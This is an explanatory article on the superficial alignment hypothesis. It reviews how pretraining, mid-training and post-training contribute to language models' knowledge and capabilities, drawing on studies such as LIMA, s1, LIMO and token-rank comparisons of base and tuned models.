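# The superficial alignment hypothesis and mid-trained base models

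## The hypothesis and the training stages it assumes

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a large language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in the long first stage of training, and that later training mostly determines the manner of its answers. In the first stage, developers train a network on a very large body of text, which uses most of the computing budget. They then train it on far smaller sets of examples until it works as a chat assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

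*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis and gave it its usual wording. It proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. A model trained on web text gives some probability to continuing a passage as a forum quarrel, an encyclopedia entry, an exam paper or a patient explanation. On this account, alignment moves the probability onto the patient explanation. "Alignment" here means only the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which is narrower than its meaning in AI safety. For that reason, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) calls models trained this way "adapted".

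Zhou and colleagues inferred that if alignment is largely a matter of learning style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model. They tested this by tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs.

### Facts, capabilities and the amount of data

The definition and its corollary contain three claims, and it is easy to argue for one while giving evidence about another. The first, about facts, is that a model learns what it knows (the boiling point of ethanol, the plot of *Hamlet*) in pretraining. The second, about capabilities, is that pretraining also supplies skills such as working through a multi-step sum or finding the bug in a program. The third, about quantity, is that tuning needs very little data.

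For a tuning set the size of LIMA's, the claim about facts is hard to doubt. The 1,000 examples come to about 750,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly one very long novel, and nobody could fit a general education into that. The claim about capabilities seems shakier. A model may have met every rule of arithmetic and still fail to apply the rules in order, and it is unclear whether a model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts "has" the capability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues complain that "knowledge" and "capabilities" lack precise definitions in the hypothesis, and they trace part of the dispute to this. Some critics took it to promise that a few examples would bring a model to its best possible score on a task. They found that on many tasks scores kept rising with more tuning, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete. Supporters need not accept that reading. (The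 abstract of *LIMA* is itself narrower than the definition: it concludes that almost all *knowledge* comes from pretraining, and leaves capabilities out.)

The claim about quantity roughly follows from the other two, but the reverse isn't true. A handful of examples might teach a model something quite new if it is short, like the rule of a simple cipher. Needing a lot of data wouldn't refute the hypothesis either, since a house style with hundreds of rules could take many thousands of examples to convey. So a result about the size of a tuning set is evidence about where facts and capabilities come from only if we also assume something about how much data it takes to teach a format and how much to teach a skill.

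Much of the supporting evidence is indirect in this way. Vergara-Browne and colleagues sort it into arguments from few training examples, from few changed parameters, and from prompts that get the desired behaviour without changing the model. All of these rest on measurements of how little it takes to adapt a model, from which researchers infer where the adapted model's abilities came from.

### The training methods

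Pretraining rests on one exercise. Software cuts text into tokens, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the network's weights, its billions of internal numbers, to make the token that really came next more probable. The quantity that training drives down is

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

summed over every position t in the text. The product of this exercise is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or may add four more questions, since lists of questions also occur on the web.

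Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss, but the training text now consists of prompts paired with target responses. Developers often compute the loss only on the responses, so that the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions. *SmolLM3* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how it built a small open model, describes SFT of this kind. LIMA's tuning consisted only of SFT.

Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a second model to people's choices and train the assistant to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the second model. It treats

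β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

as the reward for giving response y to prompt x, where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this training began, and β controls how far the two may drift apart. Training raises the reward of the better response relative to the worse one. The "preferences" need not come from people. For SmolLM3's reasoning mode, Hugging Face took the better responses from Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and the worse ones from a model in the same series about a fiftieth of the size.

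Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no target responses. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer (for example, by comparing a number or running code against tests), and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The model therefore learns from text it wrote itself. If every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem, so RLVR depends a good deal on what the model can already do when RLVR begins.

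Post-training is all training after the base model is finished. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists a typical sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR.

### Mid-training

Zhou and colleagues described the training of language models as two stages: unsupervised pretraining from raw text, then instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers have since added a third stage between them, called mid-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as training with the same next-token objective as pretraining, on a curated blend of data, to strengthen particular skills such as mathematics, coding or handling long documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between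 pretraining and post-training, usually on more specialised data, with some general pretraining text still mixed in. This mixing distinguishes mid-training from continued pretraining, in which developers typically switch entirely to the specialised text.

*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual kinds of mid-training data. Some are better versions of what the model has already seen, such as filtered web pages, code and mathematical text. Others are synthetic textbooks, questions with answers, instructions with responses, and solutions written out step by step. Mid-training data can overlap closely with post-training data. The mix for MiniCPM, a small Chinese model, included UltraChat and SlimOrca, two datasets of the kind others use for SFT. OLMo 2's mix included material from Flan, a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions, and the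 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions with a smaller, separate test set.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, usually falls during mid-training. Developers keep it high while the model trains on trillions of tokens of mixed quality, then lower it so that the weights settle, and they save much of their best data for this later period. Tu and colleagues report that pairing the better data with a falling rate improves results. In their table, the rate for the largest OLMo 2 model climbs to 0.0006, declines to a tenth of that over 6.5 trillion tokens, and then falls linearly to zero. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face held the rate constant until the last tenth of the training steps and then lowered it linearly to zero. The company added instruction and reasoning datasets, the most assistant-like text in the run, during that last tenth.

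Liu and colleagues expect mid-training to be shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training, but its length varies widely within those bounds. Mo and colleagues' table lists 20 billion tokens of mid-training for MiniCPM, after a trillion of pretraining, and 5 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, after 30 trillion of pretraining and before a further stage on long documents. The stages rank in much the same order by computing time. In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) report that their Italian and English model took roughly 235,000 GPU hours of pretraining, 12,000 of mid-training and 4,000 of post-training, with another 2,000 to adapt it to long texts.

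Developers now routinely include instruction data in this stage. Of the 17 models in the table by Mo and colleagues, 13 had instruction or question-and-answer data in mid-training and 9 had reasoning data. Only DeepSeek-V3 had neither. The sample leans towards developers who disclose their data, and deciding which models to mark is partly a matter of judgement. A similar table by Tu and colleagues marks a model only where its developers explicitly mention instruction following as an aim of mid-training, and it has noticeably more gaps. Even so, researchers should assume that a recent base model has already been trained on instructions.

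### Two open models, stage by stage

Few developers publish enough to show how the stages compare, but Hugging Face does for SmolLM3, and the Allen Institute does for Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. Vergara-Browne and colleagues took the following token counts from the developers' reports.

| Stage | SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | Olmo 3 7B (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 trillion | 5.93 trillion |
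| Mid-training | 3.2 trillion | 150 billion |
| Post-training | 37.5 billion (unique tokens) | 45 billion (whole Olmo 3 family) |

SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 have post-training of similar size but very different amounts of mid-training. SmolLM3's mid-training is two fifths the size of its pretraining and about 85 times the size of its post-training. Olmo 3's is about a fortieth the size of its pretraining and only a little over three times the size of its post-training. The 37.5 billion tokens in the bottom row are still 50,000 times the size of LIMA's tuning set, so the argument that a tuning set is too small to hold many facts does not apply to them.

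The SmolLM3 column also depends on where one divides the training stages, and Hugging Face divided them differently. It counts three successive mixtures, totaling 11.1 trillion tokens, as pretraining, and calls two later, shorter steps mid-training. The first step used 100 billion tokens to lengthen the texts the model can handle. The second trained the model four times on a dataset of 35 billion tokens of worked reasoning, for about 140 billion tokens in all. Vergara-Browne and colleagues moved the second and third mixtures into mid-training. They also seem to have moved the reasoning step into post-training, since their post-training total of 37.5 billion tokens is hard to reach without those 35 billion when the SFT data came to only 1.8 billion. Hugging Face's model card for the base model also lists the reasoning step under post-training, which conflicts with the company's own longer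 account. Without that step, SmolLM3's post-training shrinks to about 2.5 billion unique tokens.

### Two senses of "base model"

Because of mid-training, the term "base model" can now refer to either of two checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights. A raw base model is the checkpoint at the end of the first pretraining stage. A mid-trained base model is the checkpoint after mid-training, and it is usually the one developers release as "base". *2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists both a pretraining mix and a mid-training mix as the data for its base models. SmolLM3's released base model had also been trained on the mixture with instruction and reasoning data, but had not gone through the later 140-billion-token reasoning step.

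Researchers can get a raw base model only if its developers publish checkpoints from partway through training, as the Allen Institute does. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the last checkpoints from the first training stage of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, and they generally use "pre-trained model" to mean these checkpoints. In other papers the phrase may mean the released base. For some models, neither is available. *Olmo 3* (2025) points out, for example, that Qwen 3 32B, its closest competitor, has no released base. The Olmo developers also trained a model by reinforcement learning directly from their base, without SFT, so that others could study how a base model's data affects what reinforcement learning achieves.

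"Raw" is also a matter of degree. The first SmolLM3 mixture already included pages from Stack Exchange, the group of question-and-answer sites from which Zhou and colleagues took 400 of their 1,000 tuning examples. Training on the open web always includes some questions followed by helpful answers, but a raw base model's training doesn't concentrate them near the end.

LIMA defines the hypothesis in terms of pretraining and alignment, without accounting for the mid-training that now comes between them. Whether the hypothesis holds for a given fact or capability of a finished assistant depends on when the model acquired it. If the raw base model already has it, and later training only makes it easier to call up, the hypothesis holds. If it first appears in post-training, the hypothesis fails for that case, however one classifies mid-training. If it first appears in mid-training, the hypothesis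 fails if mid-training counts as alignment, and holds merely by definition if mid-training counts as pretraining. The result can differ between facts and capabilities, and from one capability to another.

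## Tuning on a small set of examples

LIMA (Zhou et al., 2023) ran the oldest test of the hypothesis by tuning Meta's LLaMA 65B on a small set of examples. The paper mentions no mid-training, so the model was probably close to a raw base model. Some of the best-known later experiments started from quite different models.

### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts and responses in a similar style. Besides the 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, they used 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 items from an existing collection of instruction tasks. They wrote the last 200 answers themselves. They removed Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and changed the usual opening of the wikiHow articles from "This article" to "The following answer".

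Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 300 new prompts, 230 of their own and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response to a prompt with another model's and said which was better, or that neither was significantly better. The other models were GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard, OpenAI's DaVinci003 (tuned with human feedback), and a version of Alpaca that the researchers made by tuning the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples.

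| Opponent | LIMA better | Neither | Opponent better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The abstract of *LIMA* adds the first two columns and reports that LIMA's response was as good or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003.

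The Alpaca row is the most informative for the hypothesis, though it isn't mentioned in the abstract. LIMA and Alpaca share a base model, so the difference between them comes from the tuning data, and Alpaca did worse with 52 times as many examples. The commercial models differed in pretraining as well as tuning, so a win over DaVinci003 might only mean that LLaMA was a better base.

Zhou and colleagues then varied the training data for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and asked ChatGPT to grade each response for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples in each set, training on varied questions from Stack Exchange gave better results than training on wikiHow's uniform "how to" prompts. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the grade by half a point. Making the training set sixteen times larger barely changed the grade.

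Zhou and colleagues also tested LIMA in ten live conversations, although its tuning set contained no dialogues. Its replies were excellent 45.2% of the time, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns. After they added 30 dialogues to the thousand examples and tuned again, excellent replies rose to 76.1% and failures fell to 1 in 46 turns. They concluded that the model had gained the ability in pretraining and that the dialogues had elicited it. Ten conversations is a tiny sample, but their conclusion seems right here, because 30 dialogues are unlikely to have taught the model what a conversation is.

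### What a preference vote measures

An early forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, objected to counting ties with wins in LIMA's results, since a tie only meant that the judge saw no significant difference. It estimated that, without ties, LIMA would win 54% of the time against DaVinci003, 45% against Bard and 29% against GPT-4. The post also complained that Zhou and colleagues had run no standard benchmarks, such as exam questions, code execution or tests of common falsehoods.

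Some replies defended the original design. One commenter thought human judgement better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many are badly made. Another pointed out that alignment training is very unlikely to improve scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. If so, LIMA's MMLU score would mostly have measured LLaMA's capabilities. But the claim about capabilities needs a comparison of lightly and heavily tuned models on problems with right and wrong answers, and *LIMA* doesn't include one.

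A preference vote is a poor substitute because the judge sees two responses and no answer key. Judges can see tone, structure and thoroughness at a glance, but to find an error in the fourth line of a calculation they have to redo it. Many of LIMA's prompts also had no single right answer, since they asked for things like advice, travel plans and alternate history. So the votes are decent evidence that a thousand examples can convey an assistant's manner, which few people dispute, but much weaker evidence about whether the model can do as much as one with more tuning.

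### Scores that keep rising

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) scored models on tests with correct answers instead of by votes. They tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples, from 100 to 10,000 or more where the data allowed. The tasks were grade-school maths (GSM8K), questions that need two facts chained together (SubQA), coding, and following detailed instructions. They wrote that they chose base models because instruct models had probably already been tuned extensively on such tasks.

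Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

P = a·D^(1/b),

where a larger b means a flatter curve. For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K they fitted a = 19.47 and b = 7.66. The fitted curve gives about 36% accuracy at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at the full 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about 1.35. In coding the same model's b was 23.43, so ten times the data bought only a tenth more accuracy. (The formula can only describe a middle stretch. It gives zero for a model with no tuning, and for Llama-3 8B on GSM8K it would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.)

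Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand GSM8K problems. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA-tuned copy scored 14.7% and the maths-tuned copy 46.5%. They then had GPT-4o compare the two sets of responses using the judging prompt from *LIMA*. It preferred the LIMA-tuned copy's responses, which were friendlier but usually wrong, 84.4% of the time and the maths-tuned copy's 0.24% of the time.

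The judge was a model, but Zhou and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers almost as often as the workers agreed with each other. On the chained questions, the votes favored the more accurate model. The task-tuned copy had 36% accuracy against 21% and received 57% of the votes against 20%. Even so, the failure on GSM8K is bad enough to rule out preference votes as evidence about mathematical ability.

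To find out what the extra examples were improving, Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers from base and tuned models and had GPT-4o label each one for format errors, reasoning errors and, in maths, arithmetic errors. Most format errors disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis describes format well and capabilities badly, and called it "at best, an over-simplification".

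They supported this by showing that, across the tuned models, the total number of maths mistakes correlated with both reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) and format errors (r² = 0.93). The levelling-off of format errors is better evidence, and these figures add very little to it, because each comes from a handful of tuning levels and a wrong answer to a word problem will nearly always contain a reasoning error.

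### A new skill, or an old one called up slowly

The rising curve refutes the claim about quantity only if that claim meant that a few examples would bring a model to its best possible score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis must first specify a target score. It is harder to determine whether the rise also refutes the claim about capabilities.

A GSM8K problem illustrates the difficulty. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May; how many does she sell altogether? The solution in the training set halves 48 and adds the two numbers. A model pretrained on a large part of the web has surely seen both operations, and thousands of similar problems. Suppose it solves such problems one time in ten, because it sometimes halves the wrong number or starts answering another question. Tuning might raise that to six times in ten without teaching it any step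 it lacked. Alternatively, the model might have been unable to track several quantities at once, and have learned to do so from the 7,500 solutions. Accuracy rises along much the same curve in both cases. Reasoning errors also fall in both, because a model that applies a skill unreliably makes reasoning errors too.

Raghavendra and colleagues partly concede this. They write that models can improve their reasoning during post-training, "or learn to apply it effectively", and the experiment would need to distinguish these two possibilities. Their scoring makes that harder. To isolate the gains from tuning, they gave the models no worked examples in the prompt, which tests a base model at its weakest. If the base model did nearly as well as the tuned one after reading a few solutions, or often got the answer somewhere in a batch of attempts, that would suggest slow elicitation, whereas failure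 under those conditions too would suggest a new skill.

Other results in the paper suggest elicitation but don't prove it. The curves for different base models did not cross, so a model that was better at a task with little tuning stayed better with a lot. This would happen if most of the ability came from earlier training, but also if stronger base models learned faster from the same examples. Raghavendra and colleagues favour the second explanation, that pretraining prepares a model to learn. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the rise, since the maths-tuned models improved similarly on GSM1k, a newer set of problems of the same type.

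In a later summary of his experiments, Raghavendra makes a weaker claim. He writes that many capabilities are hidden in a base model and hard to use, so it is hard to tell whether the model had learned a given one in the first place. He says that a little SFT gives a model the style of multi-step reasoning, often with wrong results, and that more SFT improves its accuracy with diminishing returns.

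How much this weakens the hypothesis depends on what counts as having a capability. If it means solving most problems of a kind when simply asked, then Llama-3 8B acquired grade-school maths in post-training. If it means being able to produce a correct solution at all, the curve doesn't show whether the model acquired the capability in post-training or already had it.

### Facts from after pretraining

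Raghavendra and colleagues tested the claim about facts separately. Their dataset, Facts100, covers 100 news events from after March 2023, which they give as the end of Llama-3 8B's pretraining data. They paired each event with a direct question and a two-step question. One event was that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question was who the artist was, and the two-step question was who the artist's father was. During pretraining, the model could have learned who her father is, but not that she had the most streamed song of the year.

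The study compared the base model with a copy already tuned on data without recent news to answer chained questions. Each model was then either tuned further on direct questions and answers about the recent events or given the relevant event in its prompt.

| How the model learned of the event | Base model: direct / two-step | Tuned for chained questions: direct / two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% / 12% | 32% / 27% |
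| Further tuning | 65% / 37% | 81% / 55% |
| Event in the prompt | 49% / 34% | 86% / 71% |

The direct scores after further tuning mean little, because the models had trained on those questions. The two-step scores are a fairer test. They rose from 12% to 37% for the base model and from 27% to 55% for the tuned copy, which shows that tuning can add facts that a model then uses. So the claim about facts can only describe what post-training usually does, not what it can do, and what it usually does depends on what developers put into it. LIMA's examples contained little that LLaMA could not have read already, but a tuning set full of recent news could teach a model new facts.

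The top row is odd, and Raghavendra and colleagues give it little attention. Tuning on chained questions took the model from 8% to 32% on events supposedly absent from its pretraining data, without supplying any new facts. Either many of the answers were guessable or some of the events were in that data. In both cases the tuning helped the model answer from what it already had, which is plain elicitation.

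The bottom row, where the prompt included the event, is relevant to capabilities. The base model only had to read the event and recall one older fact, but it scored 34%, compared with 71% for the tuned copy. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested a base model tuned on LIMA's examples. It scored 48% on the same prompts, so general practice at answering questions closed more than a third of the gap. Tuning on 2,700 examples of the specific task closed the rest. Again, those examples may have taught the model to chain facts, or only to do so when asked.

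### Lambert's objection

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on post-training, accepts most of the hypothesis's account of where abilities come from but still thinks the hypothesis is wrong. He makes this objection in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), and at more length in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, in his newsletter Interconnects. He thinks post-training extracts and amplifies useful behaviour that the base model already has. He compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team starts the season with. The team can make the car much faster by the end of the year without replacing either.

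He rejects the word "superficial". He argues that a few thousand examples can change a model a lot and raise its scores on chat evaluations, but that those gains often fail to carry over to harder tasks, and that different data would have a far larger effect. His main example is reinforcement learning on maths problems, after which a base model writes long chains of reasoning and scores higher on a range of reasoning tests. The length and manner of those chains are in one sense a style, but the higher scores depend on them.

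He agrees with *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that post-training can teach new skills, but says the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new. He thinks it is often safer to assume that the skill appeared in the pretraining data. He also interprets the curves from very large maths tuning sets as elicitation, because most of the gain comes early. The fitted curve for Llama-3 8B on GSM8K partly matches this pattern, reaching more than half of its final height by the first 100 examples.

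Lambert and Zhou et al. therefore disagree less about where abilities come from than about how much work it takes to draw them out. They also divide the stages of training differently. In the Interconnects post, Lambert counts mid-training as part of post-training, including the high-quality data and falling learning rate at the end of a pretraining run. So when he says that post-training mostly draws out what is already there, he means what is already in something close to the raw base model. The same claim about SFT on a released base model is much weaker.

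### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025 two groups applied LIMA's method to competition mathematics, where answers can be marked right or wrong rather than judged by preference votes. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions, each with a long worked solution from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 817 problems, with solutions from people and from several models including DeepSeek-R1. Both groups tested on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

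| Model | Tuning examples | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH500, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 26.7% → 50.0% | 84.0% → 92.6% |
| s1-32B with budget forcing | 1,000 | 26.7% → 56.7% | 84.0% → 93.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 16.5% → 57.1% | 79.4% → 94.8% |

Budget forcing controls how long the model reasons. To extend the reasoning, the software blocks the marker that would end it and adds the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work. The tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

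Both "before" columns describe the same model. Its two reported AIME scores differ by ten points, or three problems out of 30, partly because Muennighoff and colleagues took the model's single most probable answer while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled ones. This difference in scoring may explain some of LIMO's larger gain on AIME. The rise "from 6.5% to 57.1%" on AIME in the abstract of *LIMO* is easy to misread, because the 6.5% belongs to a copy of the model that Ye and colleagues had tuned on 100,000 other maths solutions, which made it worse than the model they began with.

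Gains this large from so few examples look like elicitation, and the errors in Muennighoff and colleagues' training set strengthen the case. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the solutions were correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning rather than the answers. Those errors should have hurt a model that was learning mathematics from the set much more than one that was learning to write at length, check its steps and back out of dead ends. Tuning on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME and 92.8% on MATH500, no clear improvement over the chosen thousand. Similarly, when Ye and colleagues held the problems fixed and varied the solutions, tuning on the most careful solutions, with frequent checking, scored about 15 points higher on AIME than tuning on the barest ones.

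LIMO's gains also carried over to tests unlike its training data. On Chinese-language problems from a 2024 Chinese high-school math league, the score rose from 27.3% to 75.4%, although the 817 tuning examples included no Chinese problems.

However, choosing these small sets took a large search and a good deal of outside knowledge. Ye and colleagues picked their 817 problems from tens of millions, using strong models to discard the easy ones. Muennighoff and colleagues dropped every question that the model they were about to tune, or a smaller model in the same family, could already solve. A thousand examples were not enough without this kind of selection, since a random thousand from their pool reached only 36.7% on AIME, and a thousand chosen for variety alone scored 26.7%, the same as the model before tuning.

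A thousand examples weren't enough for the best available score either. In the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, a model tuned on 17,000 solutions reached 63.3% on AIME, and DeepSeek's distilled model, tuned on 800,000, reached 72.6%. These models learned from different teachers, so the number of examples may not fully explain the gap. On MATH500, all the models scored between 93% and 94.3%. Scores had levelled off by a thousand examples on the easier test but not on the harder one, which is roughly the pattern Raghavendra and colleagues found.

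### What the starting model had already learned

Both results build on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a finished assistant that Alibaba had already post-trained. Both papers call it their "base model", meaning the model they built on, but it is neither a raw base model nor a mid-trained one. Before any further tuning, it solved about four fifths of MATH500.

That changes what the experiment can show. If a thousand examples turn a model that is mediocre at competition maths into a good one, it's fair to conclude that most of what the model needed was in place before those examples arrived. For LLaMA 65B, it came from pretraining, as far as anyone can tell from *LIMA*. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it could have come from pretraining, any mid-training, or a full round of post-training, and the result doesn't show which stage supplied it. If Alibaba's post-training included many worked maths solutions, as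 seems likely for an assistant that good at maths, then s1 and LIMO show how little post-training it takes to build on earlier post-training. This is useful to anyone training a model, but it is not evidence for a hypothesis about pretraining.

Muennighoff and colleagues nonetheless attribute their result to pretraining. They suggest that the pretraining data included a large amount of reasoning, so the model already had the ability to reason and their tuning "just activates it". They liken this to the superficial alignment hypothesis, but don't test their conjecture. Ye and colleagues base their own hypothesis on the same idea. They propose that where pretraining has thoroughly encoded the knowledge of a field, a few well-made demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning.

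Ye and colleagues did test theirs, by tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same size and, they say, the same architecture as the newer model, but Alibaba trained it on poorer data, especially in mathematics and code. After tuning, it scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, against 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. This is the most useful result in either paper for judging the hypothesis, because it shows that the 817 solutions are not enough to produce the skill, and that the difference comes from something the newer model learned before tuning.

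Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. But both models are finished assistants that probably differ in post-training as well, so a single comparison can't separate the two effects. Ye and colleagues also know the earlier data only in general terms. They describe Qwen2.5's pretraining data as significantly better in maths and code, and they point to the growing share of mathematics in recent models' training. These descriptions don't show how much of the mathematics was plain text and how much was questions with worked solutions, or whether Alibaba saved it for the end of the run. Starting from the released base model would have removed the effect of Alibaba's post-training, but not the effect of any instruction data from mid-training, which can raise a base model's scores before anyone tunes it.

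Work from 2026 has repeated the conclusion more than the experiment. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes s1.1, a follow-up in which the s1 team replaced the Gemini solutions with ones from DeepSeek-R1 and tuned Qwen models of several sizes. This varied the teacher and the size of the student, but not the model family. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents s1-32B as its own work, states the finding more firmly than the original paper did. It says the success of a thousand examples reveals that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights", although s1-32B started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned.

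## Prompting a base model instead of tuning it

Two other tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis don't depend on counting tuning examples. One compares a tuned model with its base token by token. The other avoids the weight changes that even a small tuning set makes, and instead uses a prompt to try to get the base model to act as an assistant. Researchers call this in-context alignment. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, ran both tests on models of that year and took the results as direct support for the hypothesis.

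### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

The token test starts with the tuned model, which answers a question by taking its most probable token at every step. Lin and colleagues then gave the base model the same question and the answer up to some point, and looked up how the base model ranked the token that the tuned model had put next. They repeated this at every position. If o is the tuned model's token and x is the text before it, the rank is

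η = 1 + (the number of tokens v for which P_base(v | x) > P_base(o | x)).

They called a position unshifted if η is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is above 3. At a shifted position, the base model would be unlikely to write what the tuned model wrote.

Across 1,000 prompts, Llama-2 7B ranked the token chosen by Llama-2-chat, Meta's tuned version, first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The other 7.8%, where the token fell outside the top three, count as shifted. Lin and colleagues also compared Llama-2 7B with Vicuna, and Mistral 7B with Mistral-Instruct. Those two tuned models were trained with supervised fine-tuning only, while Llama-2-chat also learned from human feedback. The paper gives the shifted share for the three pairs as 5% to 7% in one place and 5% to 8% in another. The wider range fits the 7.8% figure for Llama-2 better.

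Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Hello" and "Thank" at the start, "However" and "cannot" before a refusal, "Here" before a list, and "Rem", the first piece of a closing "Remember". Facts mostly appeared at unshifted positions. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the base model's top-ranked tokens included the breed's name and most of the details of its weight and length.

The shift also shrank as the answer went on. The base model's average rank for the tuned model's token fell below five soon after the fifth token, and the probability it gave that token kept rising, to nearly 1 at the end of long answers. Lin and colleagues concluded that a base model mainly needs a suitable opening, such as "Thank you for asking! The", after which it can write the answer fluently by itself.

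Ranks are a coarse measure. When Llama-2-chat wrote that two American comic book "artists" had created Superman, the base model ranked "artists" third, with a probability of 13%, behind "writers" at 58%. But Llama-2-chat gave the two words nearly equal probabilities, 48% and 45%. A word's rank can therefore differ between models because of a near tie, and it can also stay the same when the word's probability changes a lot.

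### What 23 tokens can do

At the rates for Llama-2 7B, an answer of 300 tokens has about 233 unshifted tokens, 44 marginal ones and 23 shifted ones. In a reply about holiday plans, the 23 might be a greeting, a few list numbers and an offer of further help, but in a proof they can determine whether the model produces a proof at all. Euclid's argument that no finite list contains every prime depends on multiplying the listed primes together and adding one. Suppose that after "take the product of these primes" the tuned model writes "plus", which the base model ranks tenth. This counts as only one shifted token, and nobody would classify it as knowledge. Yet most of the remaining proof follows from it, and a base model given the text up to that word can easily supply the rest.

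The test makes the base model look better than it is, because at every position the model reads the tuned model's text and never its own. An error it would have made at token 40 has no effect on token 41. The test measures how well a base model can follow a good answer, which is easier than writing one. The shift may shrink because the base model is settling into an assistant's manner, as Lin and colleagues suggest, or simply because it has more of the solution in front of it. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which applies the same ranks to reinforcement learning, adds that averages by position can mislead when answers vary in length. An average at token 400 includes only the answers that are at least 400 tokens long.

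One flaw probably has the opposite effect. Lin and colleagues explain in an appendix that they prompted the two models differently. The tuned model got its official chat template, with a system prompt about being helpful and safe, while the base model got plain headings for the question and the answer. This difference may account for some of the measured shift, especially in the opening words.

The larger problem is that the 92.2% figure has no baseline for comparison. Much of any fluent text is predictable because words must be completed and sentences must be grammatical, so two models could agree on most tokens and still differ greatly in ability. Some later uses of the test provide a comparison. *ADEPT* (2025) applied it to base models before and after continued pretraining on specialised text, which was intended to add knowledge, and reported effective "knowledge injection" with minimal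 disruption to the token distribution. If so, a model can learn new facts with only a small shift in its token distribution.

*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the test on reasoning and maths problems after SFT and after reinforcement learning. SFT left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%, and reinforcement learning changed the base model's ranking less. The SFT figures are close to those for Llama-2-chat, even though that model was tuned for conversation rather than reasoning. The studies used different models and questions, but the similarity suggests that the share of shifted tokens reveals little about what kind of thing the tuning taught.

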